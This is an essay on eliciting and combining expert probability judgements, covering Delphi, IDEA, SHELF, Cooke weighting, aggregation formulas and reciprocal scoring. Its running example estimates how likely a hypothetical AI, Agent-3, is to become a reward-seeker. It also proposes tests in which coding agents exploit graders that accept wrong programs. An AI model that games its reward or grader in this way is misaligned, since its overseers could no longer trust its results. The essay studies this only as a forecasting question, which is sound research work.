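The two ranges differ mainly at the lower end. The first method's range starts at 0%, though the expert never suggested that the share might be zero, and at 90% confidence it would start at −2.5%, which is impossible. Log-odds avoid this because they always convert back to a share strictly between 0% and 100%. The choice of method could also affect a decision. The two colleagues' safeguard is worth funding if the probability is above 1%, so every value in a range that starts at 3% supports funding it, but a range that starts at 0% includes values that don't.

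Both methods assume that the distances grow in proportion to the confidence. If the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve in log-odds, the multiplier should be 1.52 instead of 1.33, and the range becomes 2% to 67%. The organisers should therefore show her the stretched range and ask whether she is 80% sure of it. Stretching also doesn't correct for overconfidence, since it accepts her stated 60% confidence. To correct for it, the organisers would have to change her answer on their own authority, which two of the 16 guidelines compared in *Review of SEE guidelines* advise against.

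For the probability of a single event, such as whether Agent-3 itself will be a reward-seeker, IDEA omits the fourth step, and experts give only the lowest plausible value, the highest and their best guess. Agent-3 will either be a reward-seeker or not, so there is no true percentage for the range to contain, and being "60% confident" in the range would have no clear meaning. Asking for the lowest and highest values is meant to make experts think of reasons on both sides. Hanea and colleagues advise using only the best guess in later calculations. They say the idea that giving the other two values improves the best guess is sensible but hasn't been tested enough.

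### Showing experts each other's answers

A Delphi facilitator sends experts a form with the question and collects their probabilities and reasons. The facilitator then returns a summary without names, asks everyone to answer again, and stops when the answers settle or after a fixed number of rounds. Anonymity lets a doctoral student contradict a famous professor. The method also works with large groups. Saeri and colleagues used it with 272 experts.

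Because the experts never meet, a misunderstanding can go uncorrected through every round. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a version of Delphi that asks for probability distributions, it emailed the experts detailed instructions, and their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood the instructions. A facilitator should run a practice question and check the completed forms before anyone starts on the real question.

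Suppose five experts first put the share of reward-seeking runs at 2%, 5%, 20%, 40% and 70%. After reading the summary, they answer 10%, 12%, 20%, 25% and 40%. The median is still 20%, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 68 points to 30. The expert who said 70% may have learned of an experiment she hadn't known about, which adds to what the group knows. But she may have just felt uncomfortable so far from the others, in which case the group looks more certain without knowing more. On most subjects, later data can expose agreement that came from social pressure, but nobody will ever carry out these 1,000 runs. The facilitator can at least ask everyone who changes their answer which argument persuaded them, and publish both rounds.

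IDEA keeps the two private rounds and adds a discussion between them. The facilitator shows the first answers, asks what evidence supports the highest and lowest, and encourages the group to think of how each could be wrong. The experts don't have to agree. Afterwards they answer again in private, and the facilitator averages the results. According to *Review of SEE guidelines*, the experts also don't see the background material until after the first round, so they don't all start from the same document.

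In the few IDEA data sets that Hanea and colleagues discuss, experts stayed close to their first answers unless they heard good reasons to change them, and discussion usually improved the group's answer. Those questions had answers that somebody could look up or wait for, and on such questions one member of a group often knows a fact that the others lack. A group discussing Agent-3 will mostly exchange arguments that its members have already heard, so it may gain less. Discussion is still worthwhile because it shows whether everyone means the same thing by "reward-seeking".

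### Agreeing on what an impartial observer would believe

SHELF requires more work from the experts and much more from the facilitator. O'Hagan describes a one-day workshop he ran in 2014 for a British government project on demand for health services. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice question and a dossier of the relevant evidence, and started on the real question at 14:15.

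Each expert first wrote down, in private, the lowest and highest plausible values. O'Hagan's test of this range is to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. An expert who would believe the report, rather than suspect a mistake, should widen the range. The experts then gave a median, the value they thought the truth was equally likely to fall above or below, and split the range on each side of it into two equally likely parts. This avoids asking for 90% or 95% ranges, which people judge badly.

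The facilitator then reveals all the answers and asks the experts to explain their differences by pointing to the dossier. They also have to draw out quiet members and stop people from repeating arguments, since an argument isn't twice as strong when two people make it.

The experts will still disagree after a good discussion, so a SHELF facilitator asks them to agree on what a rational impartial observer (RIO) would believe after seeing their private answers and hearing the debate. To keep them from haggling over their own medians, the facilitator can ask a new kind of question, such as how probable RIO would think it is that the rate rises by more than 4%. O'Hagan says that groups in his workshops have always agreed on an answer for RIO.

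That record is encouraging, but it could also mean that experts agree too easily. In the 2014 workshop, the group put the probability of a rise of more than 4% at 20%, although only one expert had privately put it below 25%. O'Hagan questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but nobody wrote the reasons down, so he admits that a reader can't tell whether the figure is defensible.

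A dossier on Agent-3 would contain the maze experiment, some results on present-day models and a great deal of argument. With so little evidence, RIO's opinion would depend heavily on who argued best. If two experts think that about 2% of runs yield a reward-seeker and three think about 60%, an impartial observer should give most of the probability to values near 2% and near 60%. But the facilitator finishes by fitting a standard curve to the group's answers, and a curve with a single peak could peak near 30%, a value that none of the five thinks is right. When the experts split into two camps like this, the facilitator should record a separate distribution for each camp.

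Organisers also have less evidence that SHELF works. The first test of its accuracy that Hanea and colleagues know of dates from 2020 and involved three experts. The group's answer was better than any expert's private answer.

### Weighting experts by their record

Reputation is a poor guide to who gives good estimates. Hanea and colleagues cite research that found no correlation between how well people judge uncertain facts and their credentials or their peers' recommendations. Roger Cooke's classical model therefore measures performance directly. Without discussion, each expert answers the target questions and a set of seed questions, often ten or more, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

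For every question, an expert usually gives three values, and believes that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below them. These values create four bands, and over many seed questions the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If p stands for these expected shares and s for the actual shares, the mismatch is

D = Σ s × ln(s / p),

which is zero when the two agree exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. With N seed questions, it comes from comparing 2 × N × D with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions.

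| | Truth in the lowest band | Second band | Third band | Highest band | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, when a calibrated expert's would miss about once.

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with an even spread over all the values that the panel considered. Making the distributions a third as wide, while keeping their shape, raises the score by ln 3, or about 1.1. The expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, and organisers usually set it to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. If A's information score is 1.0 and B's is 2.1, their weights are 0.83 and about 0.004, so B has less than half a percent of their combined weight. Calibration scores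 can differ by factors of hundreds and information scores rarely do, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrower distributions.

Researchers test the method by setting weights with some of the seed questions and checking the weighted average on the others. In an analysis of 322 experts from 63 professional studies, the weighted averages were usually better calibrated and more informative than plain averages. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* disputes what this proves, because the tests check the weights only on other seed questions and never on the questions that the panels met to answer. The results therefore show that experts who do well on some seed questions do well on similar ones. Whether they also do well on the target question depends on how closely it resembles the seeds. O'Hagan also objects to the 5% and 95% values, for the reason the taxi exercise suggests.

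### Seed questions when nothing resembles the target

Hanea and colleagues say that seed questions must represent the target questions, come in the same format and call for the same kind of thinking. No one knows how often systems like Agent-3 become reward-seekers, so the organisers have to write seed questions about something closely related instead.

One substitute is a question about the unpublished results of an experiment on existing models. The organisers could ask, "Out of 50 small coding agents trained with a grader that accepts some wrong programs, how many will exploit the flaw in most of the tasks where they can?" This question is about training and reward, experts can answer it with a range, and the organisers can check their answers within weeks. It tests whether an expert understands small models, but it doesn't test the hard part of the target question, which is whether the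 same thing happens in a vastly more capable system. An agent can also exploit a grader without wanting reward, since several narrower habits could together produce the same behaviour.

Suppose Expert A runs such experiments every day, while Expert B is the only panel member who has studied how goals change as models grow. A will probably do better on the seed questions, and Cooke's formula could then give almost no weight to B, who knows the most about the step that matters.

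Short-term forecasts are another substitute. Panel members could predict benchmark scores six months ahead, or how many developers will report a certain kind of misbehaviour by the end of the year. These forecasts show who follows the field closely and who changes their mind when the news changes. They reveal even less about training than the experiments do, and someone may do well because they work at the company whose result they are predicting.

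Either substitute is probably most useful for showing that an expert's ranges are too narrow on questions about AI. An expert who hears that only four of her ten 90% ranges contained the truth has a good reason to widen the next one. But Hanea and colleagues see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another, and say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate even to adjacent subjects. Jackson and colleagues also note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on.

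Seed questions also leave fewer experts to answer them, because anyone who helps write them is ruled out. This matters when only a few dozen people know the subject. On an unstudied question, it therefore makes sense to use seed questions for practice and feedback, publish each expert's scores next to their answer, and weight everyone equally. Readers can then see whether the experts with good scores gave very different answers from the rest, and decide how much that matters.

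### Fifty estimates about ransomware

In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, used IDEA to study how much AI helps cybercriminals, a question on which there is little data. They built nine models of different kinds of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that a human panel worked on only one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies. A language model simulating five experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

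The ransomware model had ten risk factors, such as the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers first took estimates for a world without useful AI from incident reports and official statistics. For each factor, they then chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from a cybersecurity benchmark and asked, in effect, "If this is the hardest task that an AI can reliably solve, and the criminals have full access to it, what is the value of this factor?" The question is about a level of ability rather than a particular product, so the answers still apply when a company releases a new model.

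Pairing each of ten factors with each of five tasks gave 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a confidence level, so every expert had to write 200 numbers per round and give reasons for them. A guide to IDEA suggests about 20 questions a day, and at that rate each round would take two and a half days. To shorten the list, the researchers skipped any probability that was already at least 85% without AI, since AI could raise it by a factor of at most 1.18.

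Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached for one panel agreed to take part. They answered on their own, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then answered again. The process took weeks or months. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate that a single model takes up to a month of part-time work per expert.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI in the question became more capable. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. It is also consistent with the experts having less evidence to use when the AI was less like existing systems.

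The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. The expert with the lowest correlation was about as confident when far from the average as when close to it. This doesn't prove that the expert was overconfident, since a lone dissenter can be right.

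A simple check on the form could have caught two mistakes. One expert gave a value only a third as large as the estimate without AI, and seems to have overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks of one factor, which implies that an AI that could solve the hardest task would be no more useful to criminals than one that could solve only the easiest.

The researchers tested one reviewer with a method other organisers could copy. He was checking 12 probabilities in a model without AI, and they secretly replaced three of them with false ones, along with false reasons. He objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but the result suggests that he was reading critically and knew roughly what the numbers should be. The same test wouldn't work on the AI Goals Forecast. If somebody changed Kokotajlo's 50% for reinforcement to 25% and rewrote the argument to match,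 a careful reader might disagree with it but couldn't recognise it as false.

Murray and colleagues say that no verifiable data connect benchmark scores with real attacks, and they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Yet their panel had much more to work from than a panel on Agent-3 would, since ransomware gangs exist, their victims report losses, and every estimate started from a figure for present-day conditions.

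### Three colleagues and one afternoon

Few questions justify a month of nine experts' time. For most, three colleagues can carry out the most useful parts of the IDEA protocol in about three hours.

| Start | What they do |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Write the question down. Each person restates it in their own words, and they fix every difference. No one mentions a number. |
| 1:40 | Each gives 80% ranges for five practice questions with known answers, and they count how many contain the truth. |
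| 2:10 | Each privately writes a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, a confidence if the question is about a frequency, and the main reasons. |
| 2:40 | They reveal everything at once. Each person argues for the answer furthest from their own before defending their own. |
| 3:40 | Each privately answers again and notes which argument, if any, changed their mind. |
| 4:00 | One of them records both rounds, the reasons and the date. |

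The practice questions are for feedback only. About 12 of the 15 ranges should contain the truth. If only seven do, all three colleagues should widen their ranges before they start on the real question. Five questions are too few to show which colleague is better, because a perfectly calibrated person would have three or fewer ranges that contain the truth about a quarter of the time.

Suppose three experts' best guesses for the share of reward-seeking runs are 5%, 20% and 60% before discussion, and 10%, 20% and 35% after it. The panel should report the median, 20%, and the range of answers both before discussion (5% to 60%) and after it (10% to 35%). Reporting only the second round would hide how far apart the experts were when they answered independently.

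Cutting the panel to three has drawbacks. Hanea and colleagues say that groups of fewer than five are sensitive to outliers, and a median of three is always one person's answer. Anonymity is impossible, so a junior colleague may defer to a senior one. The discussion has no neutral facilitator. Nobody has prepared a dossier, so the three will rely on whatever they remember.

Three colleagues will tend to make the same mistakes because they work together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three are worth 1.5 independent experts by the formula for correlated errors, and adding more people from the same office would hardly help. If the team can spare another hour, one member should phone somebody who disagrees with all three of them, after they have given their private answers and before they discuss them.

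The afternoon exercise can also show whether a larger panel is worthwhile. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes a shortcut for models with many uncertain inputs. The organisers roughly estimate each input, vary it between a plausible low and high value, and save the full procedure for the inputs that change the result. The colleagues can do the same for the safeguard, which is worth funding if the probability is above 1%. If all three of their ranges lie above 1%, a larger panel probably wouldn't change the decision. If one range runs from 0.2% to 8%, a larger panel could change it and may be worth the month.

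## Combining answers that disagree

When a panel ends with three different probabilities, a formula can combine them into one number for the person who has to make the decision. The common formulas give similar results when every answer is moderate, but very different results when someone is nearly certain.

### Three formulas

Suppose n people give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The arithmetic mean is

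(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The median is the middle answer when they are in order, or the average of the middle two if n is even. For the geometric mean of odds, convert the probabilities to odds, o₁ to oₙ, multiply these together and take the nth root:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

The combined probability is O / (1 + O). Averaging the log-odds gives the same result.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 50%, 5% and 20% to reinforcement. The mean is 25% and the median is 20%. The geometric mean of their odds (1, 1/19 and 1/4) is the cube root of 1/76, or 0.236, which is a probability of 0.236 / 1.236, or 19%. The other rows of the table change one or two of the answers.

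| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 5%, 20% | 25% | 20% | 19% |
| 50%, 0.1%, 20% | 23% | 20% | 6% |
| 99.9%, 5%, 20% | 42% | 20% | 70% |
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 20% | 7% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The geometric mean of odds lets one confident person dominate the result in either direction. If Larsen had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the result would have fallen by more than two-thirds. If he had said 0%, the result would have been 0% regardless of the other answers, unless someone had said 100%.

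A confident low answer has little effect on the mean. Even a 0% from Larsen would have left it at 23%. But a high answer dominates when the others are tiny. In the last row, nearly all of the 7% comes from the person who said 20%. This matters for questions about rare catastrophes, where one worried expert can set the mean for a whole panel. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, so it also ignores a lone expert who has good reason to be confident.

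### What each formula assumes

The mean of the experts' probabilities is the right formula if exactly one expert has the correct model of the world and each is equally likely to be that expert. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. The mean of those answers is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

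The median suits a panel where some answers may be mistakes. An expert who means 10% but writes 0.1 in a box that asks for a percentage has reported 0.1%, but this error barely moves the median of a large panel.

The geometric mean of odds treats each answer as a summary of evidence. Suppose all three forecasters learn of a finding that is four times as likely if reinforcement features in Agent-3's goals. Their answers rise to 80%, 17% and 50%, and the geometric mean of odds rises from 19% to 49%. Applying the finding directly to the combined 19% also gives 49%, so the order of updating and combining doesn't matter. The same is true of the median but not of the mean, which gives 57% if the answers are combined first and 49% if they are updated first.

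Defenders of the mean can fairly reply that the finding also tests the forecasters, because Kokotajlo thought it more likely than Larsen did. If the forecasters hold rival models, Kokotajlo's should now get more weight, and the reweighted average of the updated answers is also 57%. So the choice between the formulas depends partly on whether the forecasters have rival models or different evidence.

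The geometric mean of odds also has trouble with more than two options. Suppose two experts divide 100% among options for Agent-3's main goal. The first gives 80% to reinforcement, 10% to the Spec and 10% to "other", and the second gives 10%, 80% and 10%. If we combine each option separately, we get 40%, 40% and 10%, which add up to only 90%. *Aggregating forecasts* points out that on a yes-or-no question, the method is equivalent to taking geometric means of the probabilities and rescaling them to total 100%. If we do that with these three options, "other" comes out at 15%, although both experts said 10%. The arithmetic mean keeps it at 10%. A panel that uses the geometric method should therefore settle its list of options before it sees any forecasts, since splitting or merging options can change the result.

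### Results on questions with known answers

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested formulas for combining forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the mean or the median. Pushing that result further from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing, improved the scores again.

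The researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as a default in September 2021, largely because of that study. A reader then compared the formulas on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. The scores below give recent forecasts more weight, and lower scores are better. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does.

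| Formula | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, with log-odds multiplied by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The geometric mean of odds again scored best, but the differences were small. Without the extra weight on recent forecasts, its Brier score was 0.130, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of formula. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and the mean and the geometric mean of odds did about equally well. The individual answers were between 5% and 95%, where the two formulas rarely differ much.

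Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected each person's answers for habitual over- or underconfidence and then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of individual problems. An organiser can't make that correction for an unstudied question, because it requires scored answers to similar questions.

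Sevilla's follow-up, *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, keeps the geometric mean of odds as the default but makes two exceptions. He would use the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and the median when a group contains badly calibrated outliers that nobody can identify and remove. Both exceptions could easily apply to a panel on AI goals.

### Pushing the result away from 50%

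Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each learns of a different finding that is four times as likely if the claim is true. Each now says 80%. Someone who knew both findings would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but all three formulas give 80%. Extremizing raises the combined odds to a power a, or equivalently multiplies the log-odds by a. Here a = 2 turns odds of 4 to 1 into the correct 16 to 1. If both people had learned of the same finding, 80% would already be right and a should be 1.

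*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) explains why extremizing works. In its model, forecasts differ because people have different information or use it differently. Even people who read the same articles about an election may rely on different parts of them.

Forecasters of AI goals probably share most of their evidence. Kokotajlo's further reading for reinforcement consists of one essay, a handful of responses and one experiment, and his co-authors have presumably read all of it. They may rely on different parts, so a power slightly above 1 could be justified, but no one can measure the right value without scored answers. In the data that Satopää and colleagues used, the best power was between about 1.2 and 3.9. Applied to the three answers on reinforcement, those powers give 16% and 0.35%, and the lower figure is far below any of the three answers.

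Extremizing can move an answer in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts start from 0.1%, and each has independent evidence that raises the probability to 1%. Together, their evidence justifies about 9%. But extremizing with a = 2 lowers the answer from 1% to 0.01%, because it moves answers away from 50%. It should instead move them away from the experts' starting probability, but on an unstudied question the experts may not agree on what that was.

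Sevilla was at first reluctant to recommend extremizing because researchers might have chosen a power that happened to suit their data. He tentatively recommended it in December 2021 after reading new theoretical work. In the Metaculus comparison, however, extremizing barely improved the Brier score and made the log score worse. The reader who ran the comparison suggested that Metaculus forecasters had once been underconfident and had since improved, which would leave less for extremizing to correct.

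### When the average is nobody's view

Morgan thinks it is generally better to show the range of expert judgments than to combine them. He says the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment if the experts use very different models of the science. Keith (1996) raised the same problem in a climate journal, in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*

In the split panel, one camp puts the share of reward-seeking runs at 2% and the other at 60%. The average, 31%, matches neither view and gives bad answers when used in further calculations. If a company trains ten such systems independently, the chance of at least one reward-seeker is 18% according to the first camp and over 99.9% according to the second. If the camps are equally likely to be right, the overall chance is 59%, but calculating it from the 31% average gives 98%. Morgan says experts' distributions should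 definitely not be combined if the result will go into a non-linear model, one where the output doesn't change in proportion to the input.

Weighting the camps by their size doesn't help, because the sizes depend on whom the organisers invited.

One reason to combine the answers is that readers who see five numbers will probably combine them in their heads anyway, and less carefully. Hanea and colleagues also cite evidence that the combined answers of a diverse group are more accurate and better calibrated than those of a single expert with good credentials. These are good reasons to calculate an average, but not to leave out the individual answers.

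### Taking each answer to the decision

When experts disagree, an organiser can often avoid combining their answers by working out what each one implies for the decision. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests this approach. It also says that large differences may be an advantage, because they can reveal different schools of thought.

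Suppose the two colleagues' safeguard protects against an AI that pursues reinforcement, costs $100,000, and is worth $10 million if it is needed. Its expected gain after costs is $4.9 million using Kokotajlo's 50%, $1.9 million using Lifland's 20%, and $400,000 using Larsen's 5%. The safeguard is worth funding at all three probabilities, so the colleagues don't need a formula for combining them.

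If the safeguard cost $1 million, it would be worth funding only if the probability were above 10%. Larsen's answer implies an expected loss of $500,000, too little to justify the cost, but all three formulas would still give a probability above 10%. If Larsen had said 0.1%, the decision would depend on the formula, because the mean (23%) and the median (20%) would be above 10% and the geometric mean of odds (6%) would be below it.

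At that point, investigating the disagreement makes more sense than arguing about formulas. For example, the colleagues could ask all three forecasters what they would believe if an AI took a large reward for something plainly against its Spec in a test. If that result would move Larsen above 10%, or its absence would move the other two below 10%, the colleagues should consider paying for the test first. If no feasible test would change the forecasters' answers, the colleagues have to decide whose model they find more believable, and should say openly that they did so.

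### What to report

The AI Goals Forecast prints every answer, so readers can combine them with whichever formula they like. A report that gives only "20%" could come from three people who all said 20%, or from three who said 1%, 20% and 90%. *Communicating Uncertainty* similarly reproduces a chart of experts' judgments about whether the H5N1 bird flu virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years.

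Translating the result into a word such as "likely" would be worse. Morgan reports that members of a committee of scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency differed by four orders of magnitude in the lowest probability they would call "likely".

A report should also give each expert's reasons. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires organisers to record them. In many of his interviews, Morgan brought a junior colleague who had recently reviewed the literature and could point out when an answer seemed to conflict with a published result. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the result and changed the answer. More often, the expert knew about it but didn't trust how the group that published it calibrated its instruments. Without that explanation, a reader might think the expert hadn't read the paper.

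Each number also needs a note on how far new information or more thought would move it. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, calls this resilience, and objects to rounding a number to show that it is uncertain. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan this year. If they round this to 10% to seem less sure, anything later calculated by multiplying by it will be a sixth too low, and the reader still can't tell how uncertain they are. Lewis would keep the 12% and add that another five hours of work would probably move it by about 6 percentage points.

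When nobody expects to learn the true answer, he suggests comparing the estimate with one from a better source. For example, the forecaster could say that a panel of superforecasters would probably give a median between 0% and 45%. Stating the estimate's resilience in the same sentence as the number also addresses much of the worry about false precision.

Agreement among experts doesn't show that their estimates are resilient. Three people who have skimmed the same essay might all say 20%, then all change their minds after reading a reply to it. Three others who have studied the subject for years might give 5%, 20% and 50% and expect little to move them. Resilience also depends on the kind of new information. An expert on AI goals may expect another hour's thought to change their estimate little and one good experiment on a large model to change it a lot, so the report should specify which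 kind of information the expert had in mind.

### One number or a range

Some people prefer to give a range, such as 1% to 10%, and refuse to name a single number inside it. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. It differs from a 5% credence with low resilience, meaning one that new evidence could easily change, because someone with that credence is still willing to bet at 5%.

The argument for a range is that evidence can be too weak to support any particular number. A person might feel sure that a probability is between 1% and 10% but have no reason to prefer 3.2% to 5.5%, the two figures the formulas give for that range. Reporting either would express an opinion the person doesn't have. EFSA lets experts give bounds on a probability, and bounds can be enough for a decision. If an expert is sure only that the risk is below 1%, that is enough to reject the $100,000 safeguard.

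The argument for a single number is that people have to act. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a person who would bet on a claim at 1% and against it at 10%, but would not bet either way in between. Suppose somebody offers to sell her, for 4 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and she declines. A minute later, somebody else offers to buy an identical ticket from her for 6 cents, and she declines again. Taking both offers would have earned her 2 cents for certain. Anyone with a single credence would have taken at least one, since every number is either above 4% or below 6%. Her best defence is that she would have taken both had she known the second was coming, but people often have to decide without knowing what they will be offered next.

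Ranges can also be slow to respond to evidence. A finding that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false moves a range of 1% to 10% up to about 4% to 31%. But if an expert starts with a range of 0% to 100%, the same finding doesn't change it, because four times zero odds is still zero, and a probability of 100% also stays where it is.

A range that includes the threshold for a decision can't settle that decision without an extra rule. If the colleagues' range is 0.2% to 8%, a cautious rule might be to fund the safeguard whenever any number in the range is above 1%. The decision would then depend only on the highest number, however little they believed it. An individual who has to vote therefore does better to give a single number and say how resilient it is. A panel split between rival models doesn't have to vote as one person, and can publish both camps' numbers without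 claiming that anyone believes the ones in between.

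## Judging and using estimates that cannot be scored

Suppose a panel reports a 20% credence that reinforcement will be Agent-3's main goal. If nobody ever learns what that goal was, nobody can calculate the panel's Brier score. Readers can still test the estimate in other ways, but each test detects only some kinds of mistake.

### Asking the question again

An organiser can check a member's coherence by asking the same question in different words. For example, half an hour after she gives a 20% probability that the main goal will be reinforcement, the organiser asks her how likely it is to be something else. Answers that total 100% are only mildly reassuring, because she may have remembered the first and subtracted it.

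Asking the expert the same question a month later tests whether her answer is stable. If she has learned nothing new but says 20% the first time and 4% the second, her odds have fallen by a factor of six, from 1:4 to 1:24. If the decision would change at a probability between those two answers, neither can settle it. The organiser should still keep both. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgement in safety engineering, cites some evidence that taking several judgements from one person at different times can improve accuracy.

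A stable answer can still be wrong, for example because the expert thinks of the same essay every time. It can also be uncertain. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* found this in research on risks to New Zealand bays.

### Short-term questions that bear on the long-term one

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests asking forecasters about clusters of early warning signs. Each sign should correlate strongly with the long-term outcome but weakly with the other signs, so that it adds new information. In 2015, for example, experts nominated three signs for a scenario in which AI causes major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040.

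For Agent-3, the sign could be the result of an experiment. Suppose researchers train a smaller agent under one scoring rule and then tell it that the rule has changed. An agent that cares about its score should switch to whatever the new rule rewards, while an agent with narrower habits should mostly carry on as before. The panel member thinks the agent has a 60% chance of switching if reinforcement will be Agent-3's main goal, and a 20% chance if it won't. With her 20% credence, she should predict a switch with probability

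0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28, or 28%.

If she instead says 50% when the organiser asks her about the experiment directly, her numbers are inconsistent. The organiser can also score her prediction within weeks, but the result can't show whether 60% and 20% were the right numbers to connect the experiment with Agent-3. Most of the disagreement between experts may be about those two numbers.

### Paying people to predict each other

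*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful answers to questions that may never resolve. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two independent teams, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organisers can award the prizes as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about the next century.

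The method relies on people expecting each other to work hard. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and believe that anyone who does it will get the same result, their best choice is to do it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

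Karger, Monrad and their co-authors tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known outcomes. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to scoring on the outcomes, or to a control group with no incentive for accuracy. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the control group. In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The researchers told them to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Without that instruction, a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is bad.

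A panel on AI goals doesn't meet the condition that the Bob and Charlie example depends on. Kokotajlo and Larsen both thought hard about reinforcement, and they gave it 50% and 5%. Suppose a forecaster believes 20% but expects the other team's median to be 2%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of 0.18², or about 0.032, for reporting her own view and none for reporting 2%, so she hides her disagreement. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, but nobody has a record on this subject.

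Experts have less reason to ignore facts that only they know when the other team is large. If each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%, so an expert benefits from using it. With a team of five, the chance that all of them miss it is 59%.

If both teams share a mistaken assumption, everyone can collect the full prize for a wrong answer. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues accept that reciprocal scoring involves no objective truth. They call its scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict outcomes that can be checked.

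### Prelec's truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed a score that doesn't punish people for holding a minority view. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the respondents will choose each answer. High scores go to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. A respondent who chooses answer k scores

ln(xₖ / gₖ) + Σ xⱼ × ln(yⱼ / xⱼ),

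where x is the actual share choosing an answer, g is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y is the respondent's own prediction. The sum covers all the answers. The first term rewards surprisingly common answers, and the second penalises inaccurate predictions. (Organisers can give the second term a different weight.)

Suppose ten experts say whether they believe reinforcement has more than a 10% chance of being Agent-3's main goal. Four say yes, and each predicts that 40% of the group will say yes. Six say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes.

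| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of predictions | 26.4% | 71.3% |
| First term | +0.416 | −0.173 |
| Second term | 0 | −0.105 |
| Total (rounded) | +0.416 | −0.277 |

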